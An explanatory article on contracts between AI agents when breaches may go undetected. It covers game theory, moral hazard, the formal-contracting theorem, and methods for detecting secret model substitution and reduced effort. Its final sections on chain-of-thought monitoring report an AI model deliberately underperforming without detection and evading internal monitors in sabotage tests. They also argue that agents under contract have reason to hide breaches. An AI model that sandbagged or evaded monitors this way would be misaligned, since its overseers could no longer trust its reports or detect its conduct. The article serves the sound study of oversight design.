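# Contracts between AI agents when breaches may go undetected

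## Contracts between AI agents, and what they need to observe

A formal contract between AI agents is a binding agreement, signed before they act, that transfers reward or money between them based on what an enforcer later observes. The enforcer may be a court, a payment platform or the program in which the agents run. Such contracts matter because software agents now buy, sell, negotiate and share work for different people, whose interests only partly overlap.

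An AI agent acting for an owner is selfish in the narrow sense that it pursues the objective its owner gave it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that holds its owner's banking credentials. The owner would not want it to give the money to charity, or to accept a poor deal because the other side asked nicely. Selfish agents can still gain by working together, but each may gain more by letting the others do their part and not doing its own. Promises are a weak remedy, and the paper treats them as "cheap talk", particularly between AI agents, since anyone can start or shut down an agent at will and it may have no lasting reputation to lose.

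A contract is stronger if it fines whoever breaks the agreement. In the simplest case, readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player tries to maximize its own expected payoff. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces its proposal with the Prisoner's Dilemma. (RL is reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. A later journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues spells out the abbreviation in its title.) Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

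| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

All the payoffs are losses or zero. In the traditional story, the losses are years in prison, and defecting means informing on the other prisoner.

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting gives A 1 more whatever B does, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

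That outcome is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by no longer cooperating. Games like this, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by free-riding on the others, are called *social dilemmas*.

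Language models behave much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model set-ups, built on models from 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. All but one defected nearly every time, whether or not the model reasoned step by step before answering. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored fewer points than the others as a result.

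### Adding a fine

Christoffersen and his co-authors then let the agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, both pay and the two payments cancel. The game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, because B's fine makes up half of the 3 that A loses by cooperating. Cooperating is now A's dominant action, better by 0.5 in both cases. Any fine above 1 would make it dominant, because without the fine A gained 1 by defecting.

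If the agents can also choose whether to sign, the game has two stages. Each agent first accepts or refuses the contract, and then they play. Theorists usually require more than a Nash equilibrium in games with stages, because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose B says that it will defect even under the contract unless A pays it something extra. Once the contract is in force, defecting would lower B's payoff by 0.5, so A can ignore the threat. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches.

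Working backwards, both agents know that they will each get −1 if the contract is in force and −2 if it is not. If the contract takes effect only when both accept, then accepting raises an agent's payoff by 1 when the other accepts and changes nothing when the other refuses, so both would sign. However, an agent that is certain the other will refuse loses nothing by refusing too, and Tewolde and colleagues note that universal refusal followed by universal defection is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the games they study. A contract therefore makes cooperation between selfish agents possible but does not guarantee it.

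In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract applied if the players accepted it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a contract to 0.80 with one. Contracts did better than every other arrangement they tried, including handing the decision to a mediator (0.70) and playing the same partner repeatedly (0.59).

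All of this depends on the enforcer learning who defected. In those experiments, the payments depended directly on the players' actions, which the program running the game knew. Suppose instead that the enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns only the sum of the two payoffs. From a total of −3, it can tell that exactly one agent defected, but not which one. If it fines both and passes each fine to the other, the payments cancel, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with −3. Fining one of the two at random does no better on average. The agents therefore have the same incentive to defect as in the first table, despite having signed a contract.

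Christoffersen and his co-authors extend their result well beyond this one game, provided that the contract has access to every action or that each *deviation* leaves unmistakable evidence of who committed it. A deviation is any action other than the one the contract is meant to secure.

### Hidden action and moral hazard

Economists have long studied agreements that fail this condition. They call conduct that a contract cannot directly depend on *hidden action*, and they call the resulting incentive to act against the other party's interest *moral hazard*. In the standard model, a *principal* pays for work and wants it done in a certain way, and an agent does the work and bears the effort and expense.

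*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that pays a social media influencer to post about its product. The brand can count views and sales, but it cannot see how much effort the influencer put into the post, and a flat fee gives the influencer no reason to put in any. The brand can instead tie the fee to views or sales, though these are an imperfect guide to effort.

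How imperfect can be seen in a numerical example from the same survey. An agent chooses between doing nothing, doing a moderate amount of work and doing the full amount, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal:

| | Result worth 0 | Result worth 1 | Result worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | certain | never | never |
| Moderate work | never | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Full work | never | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |

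A principal can detect an agent that does nothing, because real work never produces the worthless result. Moderate work is harder to detect. A result worth 1 is three times as likely after moderate work as after full work, but it can follow either. A principal who withheld payment whenever that result appeared would catch an agent doing moderate work half the time, and would wrongly penalise an agent doing full work one time in six. Missed breaches weaken the deterrent, and false accusations make the contract less attractive to an agent that means to comply.

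A customer of an AI service may pay for answers from an expensive language model while the provider secretly runs a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as textbook moral hazard, because the provider chooses the model and bears the computing cost while the customer sees only the text and the bill. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent privately picks both the model and the token budget, which limits how much text the model may generate while working on an answer. A provider could therefore run the model it advertised and still save money by cutting short its reasoning.

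Agents that work side by side can have the same problem with one another. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one language model gives up some of its own score to make queries whose answers mainly help the next model in line. Its teammates can only weakly observe this effort. The game is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to the influencer's case, because each agent gains from the others' diligence but loses score through its own.

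### What a party sees and what an enforcer can use

A contract may not work even when the agents can see each other's conduct. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can always work out the other's action afterwards from its own action and payoff. For example, an agent that cooperated and received −3 knows that the other defected, because no other combination gives it −3.

Both agents know exactly what happened, but this doesn't help an enforcer who sees neither the actions nor the payoffs. Suppose the enforcer relies on complaints, and whenever one agent accuses the other of defecting, the accused pays the accuser 1.5. Complaining then earns 1.5 whether or not the complaint is true, so both agents always complain and the payments cancel. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy again.

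Contract theorists therefore distinguish between what a party can *observe* and what is *contractible*, meaning recorded in a form that the contract's enforcer can read and act on. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applied this literature to AI. It starts from the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but people rarely manage to write one. The parties may not think of every circumstance, may find it too costly to draft for all of them, or may leave out an action because an enforcer could not verify it at reasonable cost.

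Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered a human designer who cannot write down everything an AI system should value. They call a variable non-contractible if the parties cannot describe it or cannot verify it to the enforcer. These two problems need different fixes, and the distinction applies to contracts between AI agents with little change.

The experiments by Wyse and colleagues deal with the first of these, establishing what the agents agreed. Their agents play a board game in which each needs the other to pay for some of its moves, and can negotiate a contract beforehand. In one version, a language model acting as judge turns the agreement into structured data specifying the square, the payer and the chip colour, and the game makes the payments automatically. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether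 the contract covers the proposed move. Neither version has to establish what the agents did, because the program can read every move on the board. Outside a game, a contract can state clearly which model a provider must run, but the enforcer may have no way of telling whether the provider ran it.

The phrase "at reasonable cost" also matters, because contractibility is partly the designer's choice. Paying for an inspection or changing how the agent records its work may let an enforcer check conduct that no enforcer can check today. Some agreements don't need an outside enforcer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention *relational contracts*, which the parties enforce themselves by ending valuable dealings with whoever breaks them. For these contracts, what the parties observe may be enough.

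### The question for a designer

A contract designer must determine whether complying is still each agent's best choice when some deviations leave no trace, or leave evidence that compliance could also have produced. Each step in this work uses the answers from the one before.

1. Write down the conduct that the contract should secure and the deviations that would profit an agent. For each deviation, ask whether it leaves the unmistakable trace that the formal-contracting result requires.
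2. Where it does not, measure what the monitor sees. Two figures are needed: the detection rate *p*, which is the probability that the monitor flags a deviation, and the false-alarm rate *q*, the probability that it flags an agent that complied.
3. Use *p* and *q* to work out the penalty *F* that would deter the deviation. Check that the agent can pay it, and that an agent which intends to comply would still sign.
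4. If the monitor shows only that something went wrong in a group, decide how to assign the blame, bearing in mind that fines which merely circulate among the members may cancel out.
5. If no affordable penalty is enough, look at the alternatives. The agents may deal with each other often enough to enforce the agreement themselves. The designer can also pay for inspections, reward measured results instead of prescribed conduct, or require agents to act in ways that they can later prove.
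6. Compare the cost of the chosen arrangement with what cooperation is worth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation is worth 1 to each agent, and an agent that expects monitoring, wrongful fines and other charges to cost it more than that should not sign.

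## What the formal-contracting theorem assumes about detection

The Prisoner's Dilemma lasts one move, and one fine is enough to secure cooperation. Most work that people would give to AI agents takes many moves, and each agent's actions change the situation that all of them face later. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell prove that contracts can secure the best joint outcome in these longer games too. The proof is short and depends mainly on an assumption about what the enforcer can see.

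### The model

The setting is a *Markov game*, the standard model of several agents learning in a shared environment. It has five parts:

- a set of states, each describing the environment at one moment
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions
- a reward for each agent at each step, somewhere between −R_max and R_max
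- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value.

An agent that earned R_max at every step forever would have a total discounted reward of R_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals R_max/(1−γ). If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments, the total is 100.

Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract and each of the others accepts or refuses it. The contract takes effect only if all accept. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

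A contract θ is a rule that gives each agent a transfer, positive or negative, for each combination of state and actions. The transfers sum to zero at every step, so one agent's loss is always another's gain. If the agents take the joint action *a* in state *s*, agent *i* receives

R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a), where θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_n = 0.

*Social welfare* is the sum of all the agents' discounted rewards. Since the transfers cancel in that sum, a contract can raise welfare only by changing what the agents do.

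The agents here pay one another, and none is in charge of the others. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, a principal guides an agent with a series of contracts, paying it based on the observable outcomes of its actions.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 states that the agents maximise social welfare in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting if two conditions hold. First, every agent can see the full state. Second, either the contract may depend on every agent's action as well as on the state, or it depends on states alone and every deviation is detectable, in a sense defined below.

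The argument has four steps.

1. **Choose a plan.** Take a joint plan that maximises social welfare. It lists what each agent should do in each state. Call the total that it produces W*.
2. **Fine any departure from it.** Under the contract, an agent that takes any other action pays R_max/(1−γ) to the others. In the example above the fine is 100, as much as an agent could earn by collecting the highest possible reward forever.
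3. **Buy the others' consent.** If someone refuses, the agents play the original game, and each agent *j* gets some payoff V_j from it. The proposer adds an opening payment, to or from each of the others, that leaves agent *j* with slightly more than V_j if the contract takes effect.
4. **Check that the proposer wants this contract.** The proposer keeps almost all of W* minus the sum of the others' V_j. It cannot do better, because the total never exceeds W* and nobody accepts less than V_j. A contract that led to lower welfare would leave the proposer with less, so it would switch to this one.

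The third and fourth steps give a selfish proposer a reason to maximize the total payoff, but they also let it take nearly all the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can require the other agent to transfer almost 1 to it as a condition of signing. The proposer ends up with nearly 0, and the other agent with barely more than the −2 it would have had without the contract. The theorem guarantees efficiency, but a designer who also wants a fair division has to arrange that separately.

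With three or more agents, everyone refusing is still an equilibrium if they all vote at once. If they vote one after another, the last voter knows that its own vote decides the matter and accepts. The voter before it can predict this and also accepts, and so on back to the first.

### Whether the fine is large enough

If rewards are never negative, a fine of R_max/(1−γ) is at least as large as any possible gain from deviating. An agent that complies gets at least 0, and one that deviates gets at most R_max/(1−γ) before the fine, so at most 0 after it. At worst the agent is indifferent, and a slightly larger fine makes complying strictly better.

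But rewards in this model can be negative, and the constant is then too small. Suppose that the best plan for three agents gives the first a reward of −1 at every step and the other two a reward of 1 each. A single deviation by the first agent permanently flips the sign of all three rewards. Complying is worth −100 to the first agent, while deviating is worth 100 before the fine and 0 after it. The agent therefore deviates, and welfare falls from 100 to −100.

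Doubling the fine fixes this, because an agent can gain at most 2R_max/(1−γ) by deviating while the others comply. More generally, the fine should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, divided by 1−γ. If the enforcer can act only after seeing the next state, the fine arrives one step late and loses 1% of its value, so a fine of 200 must rise to about 202.

Doubling makes compliance each agent's best reply to compliance by the others. Other equilibria may remain, since an agent might deviate now in the hope of collecting fines from others later. The amount it can expect to collect is limited, because each of the others can guarantee itself at least −R_max/(1−γ) by complying throughout. If the enforcer reads actions, a fine above 2n × R_max/(1−γ) for *n* agents therefore rules out deviation in every equilibrium.

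The theorem survives these corrections if the contract can set fines of any size, but they matter to anyone who copies the constant into a real contract. The constant is also a worst-case figure that ignores the details of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the largest payoff has magnitude 3, but any fine above 1 is enough. A designer who knows the most profitable deviation can base the fine on the gain from it instead.

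### Why an agent cannot break the contract

In the model, an agent that departs from an agreement cannot then refuse to pay the fine, whereas a person who breaks an ordinary agreement may refuse to pay damages. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (2024), a master's-level account of the same framework, describes a contract as a binding modification to all the agents' objective functions. Once the agents have signed, the fine is part of what each of them is trying to maximise.

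An agent under contract can still take any action it could take before. If it breaks the contract, its reward for that step is its ordinary reward minus the fine, and it has no later move in which to withhold payment. It can avoid the fine only by refusing to sign or by breaking the contract in a way the enforcer can't see.

The theorem assumes that every breach is detected and that every payment owed is collected. A simulator can guarantee collection because it calculates every agent's reward. A payment platform can come close if it takes a deposit from each agent before work begins. A platform that sends an invoice afterwards can't guarantee collection, because the agent may have no money left or its owner may have shut it down.

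### Detectable deviations

When a contract can depend on actions, the enforcer compares each agent's recorded action directly with the plan and fines any agent that departed from it. The enforcer must instead infer what the agents did from the resulting state of the environment when the contract depends only on states.

The definition of *detectable deviations* says when this is possible. Take any state *s* in which the plan tells each agent what to do, and form the following sets:

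- C(s), the next states that can occur if every agent complies
- D_i(s), the next states that can occur if agent *i* takes any other action while all the others comply, with one such set for each agent.

Deviations are detectable if no next state belongs to more than one of these sets. The enforcer then checks which set the new state belongs to. If the set is C(s), nobody pays. If it is D_2(s), agent 2 deviated and pays.

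This condition is demanding because the sets contain everything that can happen, however unlikely. If compliance produces a suspicious-looking state once in a million steps, the sets overlap and the condition fails.

An AI provider might secretly run a cheaper language model than the one its customer paid for. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of candidates, and almost every candidate has some chance, often a tiny one, of being picked. The expensive model could therefore have produced nearly any answer that the cheap one gives. If the enforcer sees only the answer, the set of answers it could see from the cheap model is almost identical to the set it could see from the expensive one, even though one model may be much better than the other.

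The sets can overlap in two ways, and each needs a different remedy. If C(s) overlaps with D_i(s), the enforcer may not know whether anyone deviated. If D_1(s) overlaps with D_2(s), it may know that someone deviated but not who.

The definition also considers only one deviator at a time. This is enough to establish an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own conduct alone. But it does not protect against two agents that deviate together, perhaps because the same company owns both. Their combined effect on the environment might look exactly like compliance.

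The guarantee is lost only if a contract can depend on neither actions nor states. When actions are hidden, the theorem still applies if the resulting states show who breached the contract. A contract can't depend on states alone if the sets overlap, but it can still depend on actions if the enforcer has a reliable record of them. A designer can therefore restore the guarantee either by recording what the agents do or by changing the environment so that different conduct leads to distinguishable states.

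### Example: two agents cleaning a river

Two agents, A and B, share a river. Each morning one unit of waste enters near each agent, and each agent decides whether to remove its own unit. A clean river gives each agent a payoff of 4 a day, and each unit left in the water lowers both agents' payoffs by 2. Removing a unit lowers the payoff of the agent that removes it by 3. The current carries any remaining waste away overnight.

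If both clean, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If only A shirks, A gets 2 and B gets 2 − 3 = −1. If both shirk, each gets 0. These are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with 2 added to each, so without a contract both shirk.

The enforcer cannot watch the agents work. It can only inspect the river in the evening, and what it finds depends on the river.

| | Possible if both clean | Possible if only A shirks | Possible if only B shirks |
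|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two separate stretches | both stretches clean | A's stretch dirty, B's clean | B's stretch dirty, A's clean |
| (b) One pool | no waste | one unit of waste | one unit of waste |
| (c) Two stretches, with rain | any combination | A's stretch dirty, B's either way | B's stretch dirty, A's either way |

**(a) Shirkers can be identified from the river.** Each agent's waste stays in its own stretch, so the three sets don't overlap. Deviations are therefore detectable, and the theorem applies. If a contract requires the owner of a dirty stretch to pay 2 to the other agent, cleaning becomes the better choice for both, and the enforcer can apply the contract without seeing either agent at work.

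**(b) The river shows that someone shirked.** The waste now mixes in a single pool. One unit in the water proves that exactly one agent shirked, because the pool is always clean when both do their work. However, the pool is the same whether A or B shirked, and any transfer that punishes one of them for it rewards the other. Recording the agents' actions would solve the problem. Dyeing each agent's waste a different colour would also solve it, by turning case (b) back into case (a).

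**(c) The river may be dirty although nobody shirked.** The stretches are separate again, but on one day in ten, rain washes new waste into a stretch after its agent has cleaned it, independently of the other stretch. Cleaning is still worthwhile, since it lowers the cleaner's payoff by 3 but adds an average of 1.8 to each agent's payoff, or 3.6 in total. But compliance can now lead to any of the four combinations of clean and dirty stretches, including every one that shirking can produce. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, because a dirty stretch no longer proves that its agent shirked.

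Both (b) and (c) fail the theorem's detectability condition, but they are different problems. In (c), a shirker's stretch is dirty every evening and a diligent agent's only one evening in ten, so a fine for a dirty stretch still falls mostly on shirkers. It may well deter them, although diligent agents will sometimes pay it too. In (b), the evidence implicates both agents equally, however often the enforcer collects it. Detectable deviations are thus sufficient for a contract to work but not always necessary, so a designer whose environment fails the condition still has to find out how it fails.

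### What the experiments tested

Christoffersen and his co-authors also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five domains. Some domains are single-move games. The others unfold over time and simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource.

The theorem leaves out a difficulty that learning agents face. Whether a contract is worth signing depends on how everyone will behave under it, and agents can't predict this at the start of training. They may refuse good contracts early on and never learn what those contracts would have brought them. The team's method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, addresses this by first training the agents to play under many different contracts, and then training them to choose which ones to propose and accept.

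The trained agents reached higher social welfare in these dilemmas with contracts than without them. Christoffersen leaves groups larger than those in the experiments for future work.

The contracts were designed by hand for each domain, and their payments depended on actions or exact events that the simulator recorded. In the pollution domain, for example, an agent earned a payment for each piece of waste it cleared. In the shared-resource domain, an agent paid a charge for harvesting where little was left. The program had a record of who had cleared or harvested what, so it never missed a breach or fined an agent that had complied.

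These results are therefore good evidence that learning agents can reach the cooperative outcome when detection is perfect. They provide no evidence about contracts whose enforcer has to rely on a noisy sensor, a sample of transcripts or another model's opinion. The domains resemble case (a) of the river, with detection at least as good because the enforcer also has a record of the actions.

### Contractible features and partial observability

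The journal version by Haupt and colleagues, published in October 2024, comes closer to the conditions a designer will usually face. It covers *partial observability*, where agents see only part of the state, and general *contract spaces*, which are the sets of contracts that agents can sign.

That set depends on the *contractible features*, the facts about states and actions on which a payment may depend. In case (a) of the river, these are the conditions of the two stretches. In case (b), the only one is the total amount of waste. Any contract that depends on the total can also be written in terms of the two stretches, by adding them up, but not the reverse, so the contract space in case (a) is *richer*.

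Haupt and colleagues show that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even under partial observability. As in the earlier proof, if the proposer can use opening payments to settle who gets what, it keeps whatever is left after the others have received enough to sign, so it looks for the contract that produces the largest total welfare. Adding more contracts to choose from cannot lower the best available total. This reasoning assumes that the agents would behave the same way under a given contract whatever other contracts were available.

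The river example shows how much one additional feature can matter. Taking each day on its own, no contract that depends only on the total can make both agents certain to clean, but one can still raise welfare by paying one agent to clean while the other shirks. Suppose B pays A 1.2 when one unit of waste is left, 0.5 when none is left and nothing when two are. B then does better by shirking whatever A does, and A gets −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 by cleaning, against 0 by shirking. Social welfare is 1 a day, compared with 0 without a contract. With separate readings for the two stretches, both agents clean and welfare is 2. Adding a daily temperature reading would enlarge the contract space again, but welfare would stay at 2, the most this river allows, so "higher" in this result has to mean "at least as high".

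This is much weaker than Theorem 3.1, because it compares one contract space with another and does not show that either reaches the best possible outcome. An enforcer with poor evidence can have a richer contract space than one with no evidence and still be unable to deter anyone from breaching.

The result still gives a designer a reason to look for more features that an enforcer could use. Within the model, a richer contract space takes longer to search, so the abstract treats the design of that space as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Outside the model, someone also has to install the second sensor, maintain it and prevent either agent from tampering with it. Whether the sensor is worth adding depends on how well its readings distinguish an agent that complied from one that did not, which a designer can learn only by measuring it.

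## Finding out which deviations a monitor can see

A monitor that catches one kind of deviation may miss another completely, so a single detection rate for "cheating" is of little use. A designer needs a list of the deviations an agent could gain from and, for each one, a record that would reveal it.

### Sorting the deviations

The work has four steps.

1. **List the profitable deviations.** For each duty in the contract, ask what an agent would save or gain by neglecting it. Include partial breaches, such as running a cheaper model on one request in five, and joint ones, in which two agents depart from the agreement together.
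2. **Name the record.** Find the log, sensor reading or result that would look different after the deviation. Note who writes it, who could alter it and whether the enforcer can read it.
3. **Compare it with what compliance produces.** Ask whether an agent that complied could have left the same entry, and how often.
4. **Check the timing.** Ask when someone will read the record, and whether the enforcer can still collect a fine by then.

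The answers place each deviation in one of four classes:

- **Seen at once:** the record shows the deviation unmistakably before the enforcer settles the payment.
- **Seen late:** the record shows it, but nobody reads or understands the record until afterwards.
- **Seen only statistically:** compliance could have produced any single entry, but many entries together point to a deviation.
- **Not seen:** nothing that the enforcer can read differs between an agent that deviated and one that complied.

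Deviations that the enforcer sees immediately satisfy the detectability condition of the formal-contracting theorem. Those it sees late may also satisfy it, but the enforcer can then collect the fine only if the agent still has money to pay it. The other two classes fail the condition.

The table applies the procedure to four common deviations. The "agreed channel" is the set of tools and connections the contract allows an agent to use.

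| Deviation | Where it would show | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Running a cheaper model | The text of the answers | Statistical for a different model on every request; close to unseen for a compressed copy or occasional use |
| Reducing effort | Success rate over many tasks; the agent's written reasoning | Statistical from results; sometimes at once from reasoning |
| Sending undisclosed messages to other agents | Logs of the services the agents share | Late, or unseen if nobody logs the service |
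| Acting outside the agreed channel | Network logs; the records of whoever the agent reached | At once if the enforcer controls every exit; otherwise late or unseen |

A deviation can change class when the enforcer gains a new record or an agent learns to avoid an old one, so a designer has to check the entries against measurements.

### Cheaper models

When a provider secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it advertised, the answers may be the only evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well the switch can be detected from the answers alone. One cheaper substitute is a *quantised* copy of the advertised model, which stores its numbers at lower precision and so needs less memory and computing power.

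Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples per version could not reliably tell the answers of four open models from those of their quantised copies. On new samples, they were right between 49% and 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% with larger and smaller models of one series. The method works, but a quantised copy's answers are too similar to the original's for it to tell them apart.

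Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. They mixed genuine answers with answers from a quantised copy and set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test still raised an alarm only about 5% of the time. The detection rate *p* had fallen to the false-alarm rate *q*, so an alarm gave no information about whether the copy had been used.

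Another check is to ask the model what it is, but the reply reveals at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can change it. Comparing text word for word also fails, because the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the same models, even with random word choice switched off. The strongest software evidence came from *log probabilities*, which record the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. But a provider can decline to share them, and they vary slightly between machines even when the provider is honest.

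Later work has done much better on the easier version of the problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits "relays", companies that resell access to other firms' models. Its method relies on the fact that when language models are asked to pick a number or a colour at random, they give some answers more often than others, and these answers differ from model to model.

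The auditor puts five such questions to the official service 1,000 times each and stores the counts. An audit then puts each question to the relay 50 times, for 250 requests in total. Suppose the official service picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the relay picks it in 20 of 50. The pooled rate is 620 in 1,050, so the expected number of sevens from the relay is 29.5. The test adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over every cell of the table of counts, and here the total is 7.9. If both services ran the same model, a gap at least that large would appear about once in 200 audits. The method then combines the results of the five questions, giving most weight to those with the strongest evidence.

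Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 models, substituting each for each of the others and running 1,000 audits per pairing. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents.

That headline rate combines *p* and *q*. For each advertised name, 15 of the 16 models tested were substitutes, so accusing every relay would have been right about 94% of the time. The team set *q* at a nominal 5%. If honest relays did fail that often, the headline rate implies that *p* was at least 99.8%.

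The two studies are compatible. Miao and colleagues tested cases where a different model replaced the advertised one on every request, and none of the substitutes was a quantised copy. They only simulated partial substitution, using stored replies. When the substitute answered half the requests, the estimate of its share was typically off by 6 percentage points after 250 requests and by 3 after 1,000. The simulation assumed that the relay substituted at the same rate on every question. Detecting relays that recognise an audit and use the advertised model to answer it remains an open problem.

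The false-alarm rate can also be far higher than the nominal 5%. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed settings such as the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. After minor changes, the audit wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of trials. After moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, it wrongly flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of trials. A contract should therefore specify the settings as well as the model, so that changing either is a breach. If the contract lets providers vary the settings, the designer has to measure *q* across all the settings it allows.

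### Reduced effort

An agent can also run the right model but do less work with it than agreed. A monitor needs to see results from many tasks to detect this. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks when it does the full work and on 85% when it does less. A failure is only one and a half times as likely when the agent does less, so a single failure is weak evidence of a breach.

How many tasks would settle the question depends on how much error the designer will accept. Take a test that wrongly accuses a diligent agent 5% of the time and catches a corner-cutting one 80% of the time. In a standard normal distribution, those two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of tasks is

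n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252.

The designer therefore needs about 250 tasks and would flag an agent that completed fewer than about 217 of them. This gives *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05 for each batch of 250 tasks, not for each task. At ten tasks a day, the designer gets a result after 25 days.

The figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the tasks are independent and that the designer already knows the 90% rate. If the designer has to measure that rate at the same time, by giving a trusted agent an equal number of similar tasks, each agent needs about 540 tasks. If the gap is only 2.5 percentage points, the test needs about 950 tasks even when the rate is already known.

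All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a task succeeded. Saig and colleagues contrast free but noisy checks, such as the length of an answer, with more accurate but more expensive ones, such as human annotation. If the agent can tell which tasks will get only a free check, it can put less effort into them.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act. Another model can read this reasoning and look for signs of a deviation. If an agent writes that it will skip a step to save effort, the monitor can catch the deviation in one task, while detecting it from results alone would take hundreds of tasks.

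Models' deviations have often been explicit in their reasoning. In a technical report on a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI described models that tried to deceive automated graders and were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. An earlier OpenAI study used 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Reading the reasoning worked substantially better than watching actions alone, according to a second-hand account on Winsome Marketing's blog.

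But candour varies between models and can disappear. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a trade news site, gives the measured control as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Forkast presents the rise as an improvement, but it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence of a breach.

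OpenAI tested Astra under non-adversarial conditions, where nobody interferes with what the model reveals, and adversarial conditions, where testers push it to evade the monitor. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes this distinction from the model's system card, a document describing its capabilities and risks. Monitorability fell in OpenAI's standard tests. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

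Deliberate underperformance is the reduced effort that a contract would try to prevent. The adversarial tests show that Astra can hide it, but the findings rest largely on tests that told the model to evade, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. But an agent under contract has a reason to hide a breach even if nobody tells it to, because it pays a fine if the monitor catches the breach.

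OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, where it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better conduct, and its other alignment tests support that view. But flag counts alone are not enough to tell whether an agent misbehaved less or was detected less often, since an agent that hid half its breaches would receive as many flags as one that committed half as many.

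Newer designs may make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a more efficient architecture. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

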